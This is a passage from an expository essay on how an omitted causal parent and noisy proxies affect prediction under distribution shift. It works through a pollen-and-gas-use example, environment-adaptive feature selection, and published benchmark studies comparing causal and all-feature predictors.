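This predictor would look odd to an analyst searching for causes. The coefficient of $X$ is 1.5 although its causal coefficient is 1, because the predictor also uses $X$ to remove the effect of the weather from the pollen count. $W$ has zero correlation with $Y$, since $\mathrm{Cov}(W,Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Z) - \mathrm{Var}(X) = 0$, so an analyst who screened features one at a time would discard it.

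### Which shifts make the proxy harmful

Zuo and Wang consider three targets, each of which changes one variable from the undisturbed source: the mean of $Z$ shifts, $X$ gets extra independent noise, or $W$ gets extra independent noise. The table gives the risks of both predictors, fit in the source, when the mean shifts by 2 or the extra noise has variance 4.

| Target | $X$ alone | $X$ and $W$ |
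|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $Z$ moves by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in $X$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in $W$ | 2 | 2.5 |

If houses in the target are draughtier on average, more pollen gets in. The predictor with $W$ accounts for half of the change, while the predictor with $X$ alone misses all of it. If the mean of $Z$ moves by $m$, the risk is $2 + m^2$ without the proxy and $1.5 + 0.25m^2$ with it, so the proxy reduces risk by more when the shift is larger.

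More variable winters make no difference to either predictor, because the extra variation in $X$ also enters $W$ with the opposite sign and cancels in the sum $W + X$.

The proxy can become harmful when something disturbs $W$ itself. Suppose the target city has planted hazel trees in some streets, so that indoor pollen depends more on the street and less on the gaps around the windows. The variance of $\eta$ is 1 in the source. If it is $q$ in the target, the risk with the proxy is $1.25 + 0.25q$, which exceeds 2, the risk with $X$ alone, when $q$ is greater than 3. At $q = 17$, the strongest disturbance in Zuo and Wang's simulations, the risk with the proxy is 5.5.

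The damage comes from the fixed weight of one half, which is too large for a noisier proxy. The best weight on the reading $W + X$ is $1/(1+q)$, which gives a risk of $1 + q/(1+q)$, always below 2. At $q = 5$, as in the last row of the table, reducing the weight from $1/2$ to $1/6$ would lower the risk from 2.5 to 1.83. Even a badly disturbed proxy is therefore worth keeping if the forecaster can adjust its weight.

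### What the proxy does to invariance

When the mean of $Z$ moves by $m$, the expected outcome given each possible set of observed features is:

| Features | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| None | $m$ |
| $W$ | $m$ |
| $X$ | $X + m$ |
| $X$ and $W$ | $(3X + W + m)/2$ |

Every row contains $m$, so adding the proxy does not restore invariance. To remove $m$ completely, a proxy would have to determine $Z$ exactly, and $W$ is only a noisy measure of it. A method that requires invariance still falls back on the pooled mean. If only $X$ or $W$ is disturbed, $X$ alone is invariant, and the same method would drop the proxy even in environments where the proxy works.

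In the table, however, the proxy only partly restores invariance. The expected outcome at a given $X$ moves by $m$ between environments without the proxy and by $m/2$ with it. With $k$ such readings of $Z$, each with independent noise of variance one, it would move by $m/(k+1)$, and the risk in the source would be $1 + 1/(k+1)$. Reddy and colleagues prove more generally that adding features informative about a hidden confounder reduces the Y|X shift when environments differ in the distribution of that confounder. In their simulations, the squared error fell as they added proxies. They also argue that no finite set of proxies can fully resolve the ambiguity, which agrees with the example here, since $m/(k+1)$ never reaches zero.

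A proxy can also reflect an effect of $Y$, which may make the relation less stable. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues study the extreme case in which every cause and effect of $Y$ is hidden and the analyst has only proxies of them. They call a proxy "good" if the hidden variable behind it passes on changes between environments to $Y$, as draughtiness does. Holding such a proxy fixed partly blocks the influence of the environment. They call a proxy "bad" if the hidden variable is an effect of $Y$ that the environment also influences. Reminder letters for unpaid gas bills are an example. If the tariff doubles, the same number of reminders goes with about half as much gas, so a model that uses them depends more on the environment. Complaints to the supplier would be an "ambiguous" proxy, since people complain about both draughts and bills.

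To sort proxies into these groups, Mazaheri and colleagues look at cases that share one value of $Y$. Under their assumptions, the hidden variables are independent among such cases, so two proxies that are still dependent must reflect the same hidden variable. An analyst who knows the type of a few proxies can then classify others. The researchers also train models on auxiliary prediction tasks to extract the useful part of ambiguous proxies. On US census data from around the COVID-19 pandemic, this improved income predictions in most of the states they tested.

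In their framework, the environment acts on the hidden variables and never on the proxies directly, so pollen would always be a good proxy. Zuo and Wang allow for cases like the hazel trees, where the environment affects the proxy directly, so they want to decide separately for each target whether to use it.

### Choosing features for each environment

Environment-adaptive covariate selection relies on the fact that different shifts change the feature distribution in different ways. In the example, $\mathrm{Var}(W) - \mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(Z) + q$. A shift in the mean of $Z$ leaves this difference at 2, and so does extra noise in $X$, which raises both variances equally. Extra noise in $W$ increases the difference, and the proxy becomes harmful when the difference exceeds 4. A forecaster can check this in the target without observing $Y$.

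In general the analyst doesn't know the formula, so the method learns the rule from several labelled training environments:

1. Pool the training data and fit one predictor for each subset of the features. With $X$ and $W$ there are four, including the one that uses no features. These predictors stay fixed from here on.
2. Measure the error of every predictor in every training environment.
3. Summarise the features in each environment without using the outcomes. In the example, the summary consists of the standard deviations of $X$ and $W$ and their correlation.
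4. Train a selector that takes the summary and returns a subset, choosing the selector with the lowest average error over the training environments. In the example it is a decision tree with at most two levels of splits.
5. In the target, compute the same summary from unlabelled data and use the predictor that the selector picks.

The selector can also return weights and average the predictors. Step 4 uses the errors of all the predictors, not just which one was selected, so confusing two nearly equal subsets does little harm. The analyst doesn't need to know which features are causes.

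Zuo and Wang simulated 20 training environments for each type of shift, with 100 observations in each. Over 60 test environments, the average squared error was 3.38 with $X$ alone, 2.29 with $X$ and $W$, and 2.11 with the selector. By the risk formulas, always choosing the better of the two fixed predictors would give about 2.09, so the selector achieved nearly all of the possible improvement.

The gain depends on the training environments. If none of them disturbs the proxy, the selector doesn't learn to drop it, and its error is 2.42, the same as always keeping the proxy. If the training disturbances are half as large as the largest test disturbance, the selector still does well, with an error of 2.10. With very noisy outcomes and five observations per environment, its error is 3.96, compared with 3.34 for always keeping the proxy, because it can no longer identify the better subset.

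A method that adjusts feature weights might do better than one that only includes or excludes features, since the best weight on a noisy proxy is small but not zero. Zuo and Wang compare their selector with a "contextual" linear predictor whose coefficients all depend on the summary. In the simulation above, the contextual predictor had an error of 1.81, compared with 2.11 for the selector. But it has many more coefficients to estimate and must extrapolate when the target lies outside the range of the training environments. With eight irrelevant features added, its error rose to 3.02, while the selector's was 2.15. When the training environments contained no shifts, the error was 3.45 for the contextual predictor and 2.42 for the selector.

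### Bike rentals and census incomes

Zuo and Wang then applied the method to 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The outcome was the square root of the number of rentals, after subtracting holiday and weekday effects. The features were temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. They treated each day as an environment, divided the days into five consecutive blocks, and predicted each block from the other four.

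| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
| Environment-adaptive selection | 33.78 |
| Least squares on all four features | 35.08 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Lasso and anchor regression gave almost the same results as least squares. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset as invariant in any of the five rounds, so it always predicted the mean.

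The selector had about 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had about 13% less. With only four features and training days from both years, the contextual predictor had few coefficients to estimate and little need to extrapolate. The results support adapting to the environment, but they are weaker evidence that proxies explain the gain. All four features are plausible causes of cycling, so none is an obvious proxy to keep or drop. In every round, tuning also selected the version that averages predictors rather than the one that picks a single subset.

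The second application predicted log income from 1.66 million US census records for 2018, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as environments. Coding the categories as separate columns gave 590 features, too many to fit a predictor for every subset. Zuo and Wang instead used a continuous version that multiplies each feature by a weight between 0 and 1, and trained the weights together with the predictor and a learned summary of each environment. Its mean squared error was 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for least squares, 0.6153 for anchor regression and 0.6134 for the contextual predictor. The error was 0.4% lower than that of least squares, but errors varied between the five rounds by about eight times that difference, so there is little reason to prefer the method over least squares on these data.

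The census data show the danger of adapting every coefficient. With a fixed summary of the averages and spreads of the numeric features and the share of people in each category, the contextual predictor's error nearly doubled to 1.1792. This was mainly due to Alaska, whose summary lay far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for the selection method with the same summary and 0.78 for least squares.

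### When the features cannot settle the choice

The selector works in the simulations because the features distinguish any two shifts that call for different choices. Zuo and Wang show that adding one more type of shift, extra noise in $Z$, makes it fail. Suppose that houses in one target vary more in how draughty they are, which adds 4 to the variance of $Z$. In another target, the hazel trees add 4 to the variance of $W$. In both, $X$ has variance 1, $W$ has variance 7 and their covariance is $-1$. All the variables are normal, so the features have the same joint distribution in both targets.

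| Target | Risk of $X$ alone | Risk of $X$ and $W$ | Best weight on $W + X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra variance in $Z$ | 6 | 2.5 | 5/6 |
| Extra variance in $W$ | 2 | 2.5 | 1/6 |

In the first target, the extra variation in pollen comes from draughts, so the proxy has become more informative and the forecaster should keep it. In the second, the extra variation is unrelated to gas use, so the forecaster should drop the proxy. No rule based on unlabelled features can be right in both targets, however much data it has. The contextual predictor has the same problem because it would use the same weight in two targets that need $5/6$ and $1/6$. A shift in the mean of $W$ is also ambiguous, because either draughtier houses or more trees could cause it. When Zuo and Wang simulated such pairs, the selector chose each subset equally often in both targets, so its error fell between those of the two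 fixed predictors.

Dropping a good proxy here raises the risk by 3.5, while keeping a bad one raises it by only 0.5. A forecaster should therefore keep the proxy if they think there is more than a one in eight chance that the change is in $Z$. For larger disturbances, this break-even probability rises towards one in four. This asymmetry may be one reason why models with all the available features often beat causal ones on benchmark data. A few labelled cases from the target would remove the ambiguity, as would knowing that no trees were planted.

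### Assuming that the proxy stays intact

Some methods rule out the second target by assumption. In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) assume that the distribution of the hidden variable changes but the distribution of everything else given that variable does not. They then use proxies and unlabelled target data to correct the predictor itself.

Their key tool is a "bridge function" of the features and the proxy. In every environment, averaging this function over the proxy at each value of $X$ gives the expected outcome. In the pollen example, the bridge function is $X + (W + X)$. Its weight on the reading is 1, twice the least-squares weight. Within one environment, half the variation in the reading is noise, so the best weight is one half. Between environments, the noise averages out, and the mean of $Y$ rises one for one with the mean of the reading.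 Finding the weight of 1 therefore requires data from several sources.

To use it, the forecaster averages the reading in the target at each value of $X$ and adds $X$. If the mean of $Z$ has moved by 2, the average reading is 2 and the forecast becomes $X + 2$. This forecast has the right intercept and lowers the risk from 6 to 2. But if trees have raised the mean of $W$ by 2 and $Z$ is unchanged, the same procedure still adds 2, which raises the risk from 2 to 6.

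The method also needs enough variety among the source environments. If the hidden variable has a finite number of values, Tsai and colleagues require at least as many environments as values, a proxy with at least as many categories as values, and rank conditions. If it is continuous, no finite number of environments guarantees the right answer without further assumptions, although the correction still helped with only two in their experiments.

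The proxy may be too coarse, such as a sensor that cannot distinguish a house with leaky windows from one with leaky doors. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) group hidden values that produce the same proxy distribution into classes. They prove that the target predictor is still identifiable if the source environments mix these classes in sufficiently different proportions. However, the classes have to capture the differences that matter for the outcome. If leaky windows lose more heat than leaky doors and windows account for a larger share of the leaks in the target, the proxy data will not show that change.

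### A second proxy

A second proxy with independent noise removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose a dust sensor gives another reading of $Z$. The covariance between the pollen and dust readings rises by the added variance of $Z$ if houses vary more in how draughty they are, but doesn't change if hazel trees make the pollen count noisier. This distinguishes the two targets, which looked identical with one proxy.

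*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to protect a predictor in advance, without any data from the target. It builds on anchor regression, where the analyst chooses how large a shift in the anchor to guard against. In this paper the anchor, such as smoking or socioeconomic status, is unobserved, and only noisy proxies of it are available during training. With a single proxy in place of the anchor, the method protects against smaller shifts than the analyst intended. For example, if half of the proxy's variance is noise, an analyst who aims for shifts four times as large (in mean square) as those in training gets protection only up to 2.5 times. The analyst can't correct for this, because the proxy's noise level generally can't be estimated from the training data.

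With two proxies, Oberst and colleagues replace the variance of one proxy with the covariance between the two. Independent noise doesn't affect the covariance, so this restores the full guarantee. Both proxies have to respond to every aspect of the anchor that may shift. If pollen reflected only the windows and dust only the roof, comparing them wouldn't show how noisy either one was. The noise in one proxy also has to be independent of the noise in the other. If a dry, windy winter brings in both more pollen and more dust, the readings rise together and the houses look draughtier than they are.

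## Evidence from real datasets

In the examples so far, we knew which parent was missing because we chose the equations. With real data, nobody has a complete list of the causes of a person's income or a patient's death, so no study can compare a predictor that has every parent with one that lacks a parent. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some researchers have measured how often the relation between outcome and features changes from place to place, and in one case they found a feature whose absence seems to explain the change. Others have compared predictors based on likely causes with predictors that use every recorded feature.

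### How often the relation changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on five tabular datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, has public health insurance or has recently moved. The other two are used to predict whether a traffic accident is severe and whether a taxi ride takes more than half an hour. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points from source to target in 169 source-target pairs.

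They split each of these losses into a part due to Y|X shift and a part due to the change in the features. First they reweighted the source cases so that the features followed a "shared" distribution, concentrated on feature values that are common in both places. Then they kept this distribution and replaced the source outcomes with target outcomes. Finally they moved to the target's own features. The accuracy lost in the second step is the part due to Y|X shift, because the feature distribution doesn't change in that step. The accuracy lost in the other two steps is the other part.

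Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for pairs where Y|X shift is the main cause.) These are their main examples:

| Task | Source | Target | Points of accuracy lost | Share due to the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California | South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
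| Moved house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is a check on the method. Liu and colleagues created this shift by sampling one age group more often in the source and the other more often in the target. Age is among the features, and selection on an included feature does not change $P(Y \mid X)$, so the correct value is 0%. The row also shows that a model can lose 11 points of accuracy without any Y|X shift.

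Source accuracy was a poor guide to target accuracy when Y|X shift dominated. Liu and colleagues ran 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and measured the accuracy of every version in the source and the target. A linear fit of target accuracy against source accuracy explained 84% of the variation for the two age groups, but only 19% for California and Puerto Rico and 4% for the accident data. In the correlated-parent model in the section on worst-case error, the predictor that does best in the source can similarly do worst elsewhere.

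Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing features cause most of these shifts. For income, they suggest the missing features are economic and political factors that differ between states and that the survey does not record. They contrast this with image recognition, where the pixels contain nearly everything needed to assign the label.

The 87.2% does not estimate how often a parent is missing, because it covers only pairs with a large loss of accuracy and a missing parent is only one source of Y|X shift. The shift can also arise because the feature set contains effects of the outcome, like the gas bill, or because the place affects the outcome directly. For example, a threshold of 50,000 dollars is harder to reach where all wages are low, even for people with identical education and jobs.

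### English ability in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out what was missing for income in Puerto Rico. They first located the people for whom the relation had changed:

1. Train a classifier to tell Californians from Puerto Ricans by their features, and use it to reweight both samples to the shared distribution.
2. Fit one income model to the reweighted Californians and another to the reweighted Puerto Ricans.
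3. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts, from the features, how much the two models disagree.
4. Read off the branches with the largest disagreement.

The tree pointed to college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues reasoned that these jobs depend on communication, and that Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. The survey asks about English ability, but it is not among the nine features in the standard version of the dataset, so they added it.

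| Features | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Original nine | 81.7 | 71.4 |
| With English ability | 81.8 | 79.7 |

Adding English ability as a feature improved accuracy by 0.1 points in California and 8.3 points in Puerto Rico. An analyst who chose features by their accuracy in California would have had no reason to add it. The improvement in Puerto Rico held across all 22 algorithms. Changing the algorithm while keeping the nine features had not solved the problem.

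We would expect this if English ability were an omitted parent. It plausibly affects income, its distribution differs greatly between the two places, and it varies enough within California for a model to learn its weight there. But English ability also nearly identifies the place. Suppose wages in Puerto Rico are lower for everyone, and Californians with little English earn less for reasons unrelated to language. A model that learns this association in California will then predict low incomes for most Puerto Ricans, and will often be right, even if English has no effect on wages and is only a proxy for the local economy.

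Comparing Puerto Ricans who speak fluent English with similar Californians could separate the two explanations. The two groups should earn about the same if English was the missing parent, but the Puerto Ricans should still earn less if English was a proxy.

In South Dakota, adding English ability made no significant difference, although Y|X shift accounted for 65% of the loss, so something else had changed between California and South Dakota. Liu and colleagues describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, and it succeeded in only one of two attempts. I still find it the most convincing real example of an omitted feature causing damage that nobody could see in the source data, and the damage is the same whether English ability is a parent or a proxy.

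### Predicting from likely causes only

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the claim that causal predictors transfer better. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, with natural environments such as different groups of people. They sorted each task's features by hand, using published research and, for some medical tasks, a practitioner's advice.

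A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The larger "arguably causal" set also included features that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and features with a plausible but uncertain effect on the outcome. Some tasks also had a separate group of "anti-causal" features, which the outcome almost certainly affects.

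The diabetes survey data have 25 features. Nastl and Hardt labelled four as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They put obesity, current smoking, diet and exercise in the arguably causal set of 17, because people change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can increase their weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are among the six anti-causal features.

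The causal predictor of diabetes leaves out obesity, one of the best-known risk factors. This is the situation described in the first section, where a cautious expert drops a real cause because it might also be an effect. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge this risk. The omissions must be much larger in the intensive-care tasks, where the causal set has five of 7,491 features.

They then trained many types of models on each set of features, tuned them on source data and measured their accuracy in the source and the target. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both, up to the margin of error. With the same qualification, models with the arguably causal features were more accurate than models with only the causal features in both the source and the target. In seven tasks, the causal predictor did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

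In seven tasks, the causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy between source and target than the models with all features. They lost less only when predicting death in hospital, where they always predicted the more common outcome.

The sizes of these differences are easier to see in the work of Reddy and colleagues, who repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks. These are average accuracies for boosted trees:

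| Features | Source | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.24 | 69.92 | 11.32 |
| Arguably causal | 84.84 | 76.72 | 8.12 |
| All | 85.22 | 77.00 | 8.22 |

An online summary of the published paper, *[Paper Note] When Shift Happens*, gives lower target accuracies of 64.35, 72.80 and 72.90. The numbers may have changed in revision, but the pattern is the same.

The middle row, which uses the arguably causal set, is the most relevant to omitted parents. Going from the causal to the arguably causal set raised target accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding all the remaining features raised it by only another 0.3, so nearly all of the gain came from putting likely causes back. For neural networks, average target accuracy was 73.84 with the arguably causal set and 73.29 with all features, so the extra features did not help.

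Leaving out the arguably causal features also lowered accuracy more in the target than in the source, by 6.8 points compared with 3.6. The loss should be about equal in both if the causal set lacked only parents that are independent of its features and have the same distribution everywhere. The larger loss in the target suggests that the distribution of some missing parents had shifted. This inference is uncertain because the arguably causal set also contains features that respond to the outcome, and because accuracy depends on how many cases lie near the decision threshold.

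The anti-causal features are harder to interpret. On their own, they were no better than a constant forecast in the source in all five tasks that had them, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Adding them to the causal features still improved target accuracy in all five. This doesn't show that a parent was missing, because an effect of $Y$, such as the gas bill, contains information about the noise $\varepsilon$ even when all the parents are included. But a feature that $Y$ does not affect, directly or indirectly, cannot help if every parent is present, so an improvement from such a feature would be evidence of a missing parent.

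Methods that search for causes or invariance automatically did no better than the hand-picked sets. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned parents in only one. It also accepted no feature set on Zuo and Wang's bike rental data. Another discovery method, the PC algorithm, returned parents in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause, although this is more likely a result of unemployment.

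### What the checks removed and added

Nastl and Hardt knew that they had probably mislabelled some features, so they ran three checks:

- They removed one feature at a time from the causal set. None of the reduced sets had higher target accuracy than all features together, except in one task.
- They added one feature at a time to the arguably causal set. The enlarged sets had similar or better target accuracy.
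- They drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task. None significantly outperformed the full set, except for a few in the same task as before.

The checks make it unlikely that a single mislabeled feature explains the main result. Removing a feature tests whether the causal set includes a false cause, and adding one tests whether the arguably causal set omits a recorded cause. Neither tests for several mislabeled features at once, although the random subsets cover some of these cases.

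The checks also cannot detect a parent that the dataset never recorded. If nobody measured local wages, for example, they are missing from all 500 random subsets and from the full feature set. Comparing these sets shows which recorded features are worth keeping when wages are missing, but not how well a predictor with the complete parent set would perform.

The exception was the ASSISTments task, which is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. Every subset that did better than the full feature set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt find this odd, since the skill clearly affects whether the answer is correct, but they don't explain it.

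In this real case, leaving out a likely parent improved predictions in the target. One possible reason is that the effect of the skill changes between environments. If the schools in the source taught rounding badly and those in the target taught it well, a model that learned "rounding questions are hard" would be wrong in the target. Another possible reason is that the target contains skills that were rare in the training data, so a flexible model had to estimate their difficulty from few examples.

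### Are the causal labels wrong?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the feature sets do not satisfy the theory's assumptions. They examined the plots of each feature's Y|X shift in Nastl and Hardt's appendix for three tasks where the causal predictors did much worse. Many features labeled causal had the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income data, and age and difficulties with memory and eyesight in the insurance data. Many of the features not labeled causal barely shifted.

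Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders, since a causal mechanism should be stable. I think this goes too far. The theory implies only that the distribution of $Y$ given all its parents together is stable. As in the earlier examples with an independent $Z$, a shift in the mean of one parent changes the distribution of $Y$ given another, so plotting one feature at a time can show a shift for $X$ even when the analyst has measured and correctly labelled every parent.

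Their stronger point is that the causal sets contain only recorded features, and researchers can rarely claim to have recorded every cause. A predictor based on these sets is therefore not the causal predictor of the minimax theorem, and its failure does not count against the theorem. Nastl and Hardt agree that they are not disputing the theory, only asking how realistic its assumptions are. The distinction makes little difference to a forecaster, who doesn't have the complete parent set either way.

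Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causal features are the better choice. They generated data from

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ has variance one, and called $x$ the causal feature and $r$ the non-causal features. In the training data $s = 1$. When $s$ was also 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When $s$ was $-1$, the model with $x$ alone did better.

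However, $r$ is an input to the equation that generates $y$, so it is a parent of $y$ by the definition used here, and the predictor with $x$ alone leaves out a true cause. Switching from $s = 1$ to $s = -1$ changes the mechanism of $y$, so invariance fails even for the complete set of parents. In this simulation, leaving out $r$ helps because its effect on $y$ has reversed.

Suppose $r$ is a single feature with mean zero and variance one, independent of $x$. The predictor with both features learns the weight $b$ for $r$, but the right weight in the target is $sb$, so its risk there is $1 + (1-s)^2b^2$. The predictor without $r$ has risk $1 + s^2b^2$, which is lower when $s^2 < (1-s)^2$, or $s < 1/2$. Leaving out $r$ is therefore better whenever its effect falls below half its source value, even if the sign stays the same. With $b = 1$ and $s = -1$, the risks are 5 with $r$ and 2 without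 it.

One could also read the equation as describing a correlation, with $r$ standing in for a hidden cause whose link to $r$ reverses in the target. This is probably closer to what Machlanski and colleagues meant. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but $r$ is then a proxy, and the missing parent is the hidden cause, which neither predictor has.

### Is hidden confounding to blame?

Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's findings to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. They argue that extra features help because they are informative about the confounder. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence that the benchmark data contain such confounders is weak.

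This evidence rests on estimates of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $E$ is the environment, $X$ the features and $Y$ the outcome, the Y|X shift is $I(Y; E \mid X)$, the information that the environment gives about the outcome once the features are known. In their 2025 preprint, Reddy and colleagues estimated this shift at about 2 for seven of eight datasets, and took it and the other shifts as a sign of hidden confounding.

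These values are impossible. The outcomes are binary, so the uncertainty about $Y$ is at most 1 bit, and no variable can remove more uncertainty than there is. A consistency check gives the same verdict. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(X; E) + I(Y; E \mid X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E \mid Y)$$

because both sides equal the information that $X$ and $Y$ together give about the environment. The preprint reports estimates of all four terms, so we can use the other three to calculate what the Y|X shift should be.

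| Dataset | Reported Y-given-X shift | Value implied by the other three estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Public coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| ASSISTments | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The implied values are possible, but they are affected by errors in the other three estimates, so I wouldn't rely on them for more than the order of magnitude. The code uses the npeet library, and the online summary describes the method as a nearest-neighbour estimator. Such estimators assume continuous variables, so a label with only two values may be making them inaccurate. The preprint reports that all the estimates differ significantly from zero, but a biased estimator will give that result even when the true value is zero.

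The slides for the 2026 conference version repeat the accuracy figures but omit the table of shift estimates. They still report that, for boosted trees, the estimated Y|X shift moved in the helpful direction in 89% of the comparisons where more features improved accuracy. This is consistent with added features acting as proxies, but it depends on the same type of estimate, and the error of a nearest-neighbour estimator can change with the number of features.

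The theorem behind the explanation is also less general than it looks. For features that cause the outcome, Reddy and colleagues argue that a shifting hidden confounder makes $I(X; E \mid Y)$ at least as large as $I(X; E)$. The thermostat model is a counterexample. Let $X = Z + \eta$ and $Y = X + Z + \varepsilon$ with normal variables of variance one, and let $Z$ have a nonzero mean $m$ in one environment and mean zero in the other. The mean of $X$ then differs by $m$ between environments, so $I(X; E) > 0$. Given $Y$, however, $X$ has mean $Y/2$ and the same variance in both environments, so $I(X; E \mid Y) = 0$.

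The equation they derive, in which all the terms for shift cancel, therefore doesn't hold for every hidden confounder.

### Rival explanations

A missing parent is hard to distinguish from a changed mechanism if the parent is constant within each environment. Reddy and colleagues suggest that state policies affect both household income and the receipt of food stamps. Everybody in a state lives under the same policy, so a model trained on one state cannot learn the policy's weight even if the analyst records it. The data would look the same whether we call the policy an omitted parent or say that the mechanism for food stamps differs between states. The distinction matters in practice only when the variable varies within the source, as English ability does in California, or when there are many sources with different policies.

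Differences in measurement can also look like a missing parent. The largest Y|X share in the table at the start of this section, 100%, was for taxi rides in New York and Bogotá. Liu and colleagues cite separate public collections for the New York trips and for the taxi data from other cities, so some of the shift could come from how each collection records a ride. It could also come from traffic, an obvious missing parent, and the 100% share would be the same either way.

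Nastl and Hardt mention that other researchers have found causal methods useful for predicting hospital mortality across a change in the clinical information system. The patients and the causes of death may be the same after the change, with only the records differing. Strictly, a badly recorded cause is itself an omitted parent, because the predictor uses the record, a proxy whose noise changes, instead of the cause.

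Mislabelled causes probably explain some, but not most, of the gap between the causal predictors and the others. In Nastl and Hardt's checks, single wrong labels did not change the result, and the gap is widest for the strictest feature set, where false causes should be rarest. The more serious labelling problem is that they deliberately left out any cause that the outcome might also affect.

Mild shifts are the best explanation for why the full feature set never did worse than the causal features. As derived earlier, the source fit beats the causal coefficient until the correlation with the missing parent falls to half its source value. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features predict better only after a strong shift. Their diabetes task compares people of different races. In data from the same health survey, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on one demographic group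 had an error in another group close to the lowest that a model trained there could achieve.

Nastl and Hardt also offer a theoretical reason. They say that if every environment is a reweighted version of every other, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the outcome. Suppose 60% of people with certain features have the outcome in the source, and the target keeps everyone without the outcome but only a third of those with it. The share in the target is then 33%, so the best prediction changes from yes to no. The argument therefore assumes that there is little Y|X shift or that the features nearly determine the outcome. Neither is true when predicting income in California and Puerto Rico without English ability as a feature.

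The causal predictors lost more accuracy than the others between source and target, an average of 11.3 points compared with 8.1 with the arguably causal features, and mild shifts do not explain the difference. If a feature set includes every parent of the outcome, or lacks only parents whose distribution is stable, leaving out the other features should not increase the loss in a new environment by much. The larger loss is easier to explain if the dropped causes differed between environments. The roughly 8 points lost with the arguably causal features could come from changes in the features, parents that nobody recorded or real changes in the mechanism, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell these apart.

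## Detecting a missing parent and limiting the damage

The fitted relation between $Y$ and $X$ is more informative than accuracy. With labelled data from several environments, an analyst can regress $Y$ on $X$ separately in each one and compare the slopes, intercepts and residual variances.

### The pattern each omission leaves

In the linear model, the line fitted in environment $e$ has intercept $\gamma a_e$, slope $\beta + \gamma\delta_e$ and residual variance $\sigma^2 + \gamma^2\mathrm{Var}_e(Z \mid X)$. The connection between the missing parent $Z$ and $X$ determines which of the three differ between environments. The table assumes that $\gamma$ is positive and that all means are zero in the first environment. Where $Z$ causes $X$, the table uses the thermostat equation $X = Z + \eta$.

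| Difference in the second environment | Slope | Intercept | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ independent of $X$, mean of $Z$ up by $m$ | same | up by $\gamma m$ | same |
| $Z$ independent of $X$, $Z$ varies more | same | same | up |
| $Z$ causes $X$, mean of $Z$ up by $m$ | same | up by $\gamma m(1-\delta)$ | same |
| $Z$ causes $X$, $Z$ varies more | up | same | up |
| $Z$ causes $X$, $\eta$ varies more | down | same | up |
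| $X$ causes $Z$, $X$ varies more | same | same | same |
| $X$ causes $Z$, effect of $X$ on $Z$ weakens | closer to $\beta$ | same | same |

Two of the thermostat environments had slopes of 1.5 and 1.8. With $n$ households in each, the standard error of the difference in slopes is about $1.05/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting this difference with 80% probability at the 5% level takes roughly 100 households per environment. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about nine times as many.

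Straight lines fitted in different environments can also differ when no parent is missing. If $Y$ is proportional to $X^2$, a line fitted where $X$ is near 2 is twice as steep as one fitted where $X$ is near 1, although $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in both places. The analyst should therefore compare environments over the range of $X$ that they share, or fit a flexible curve.

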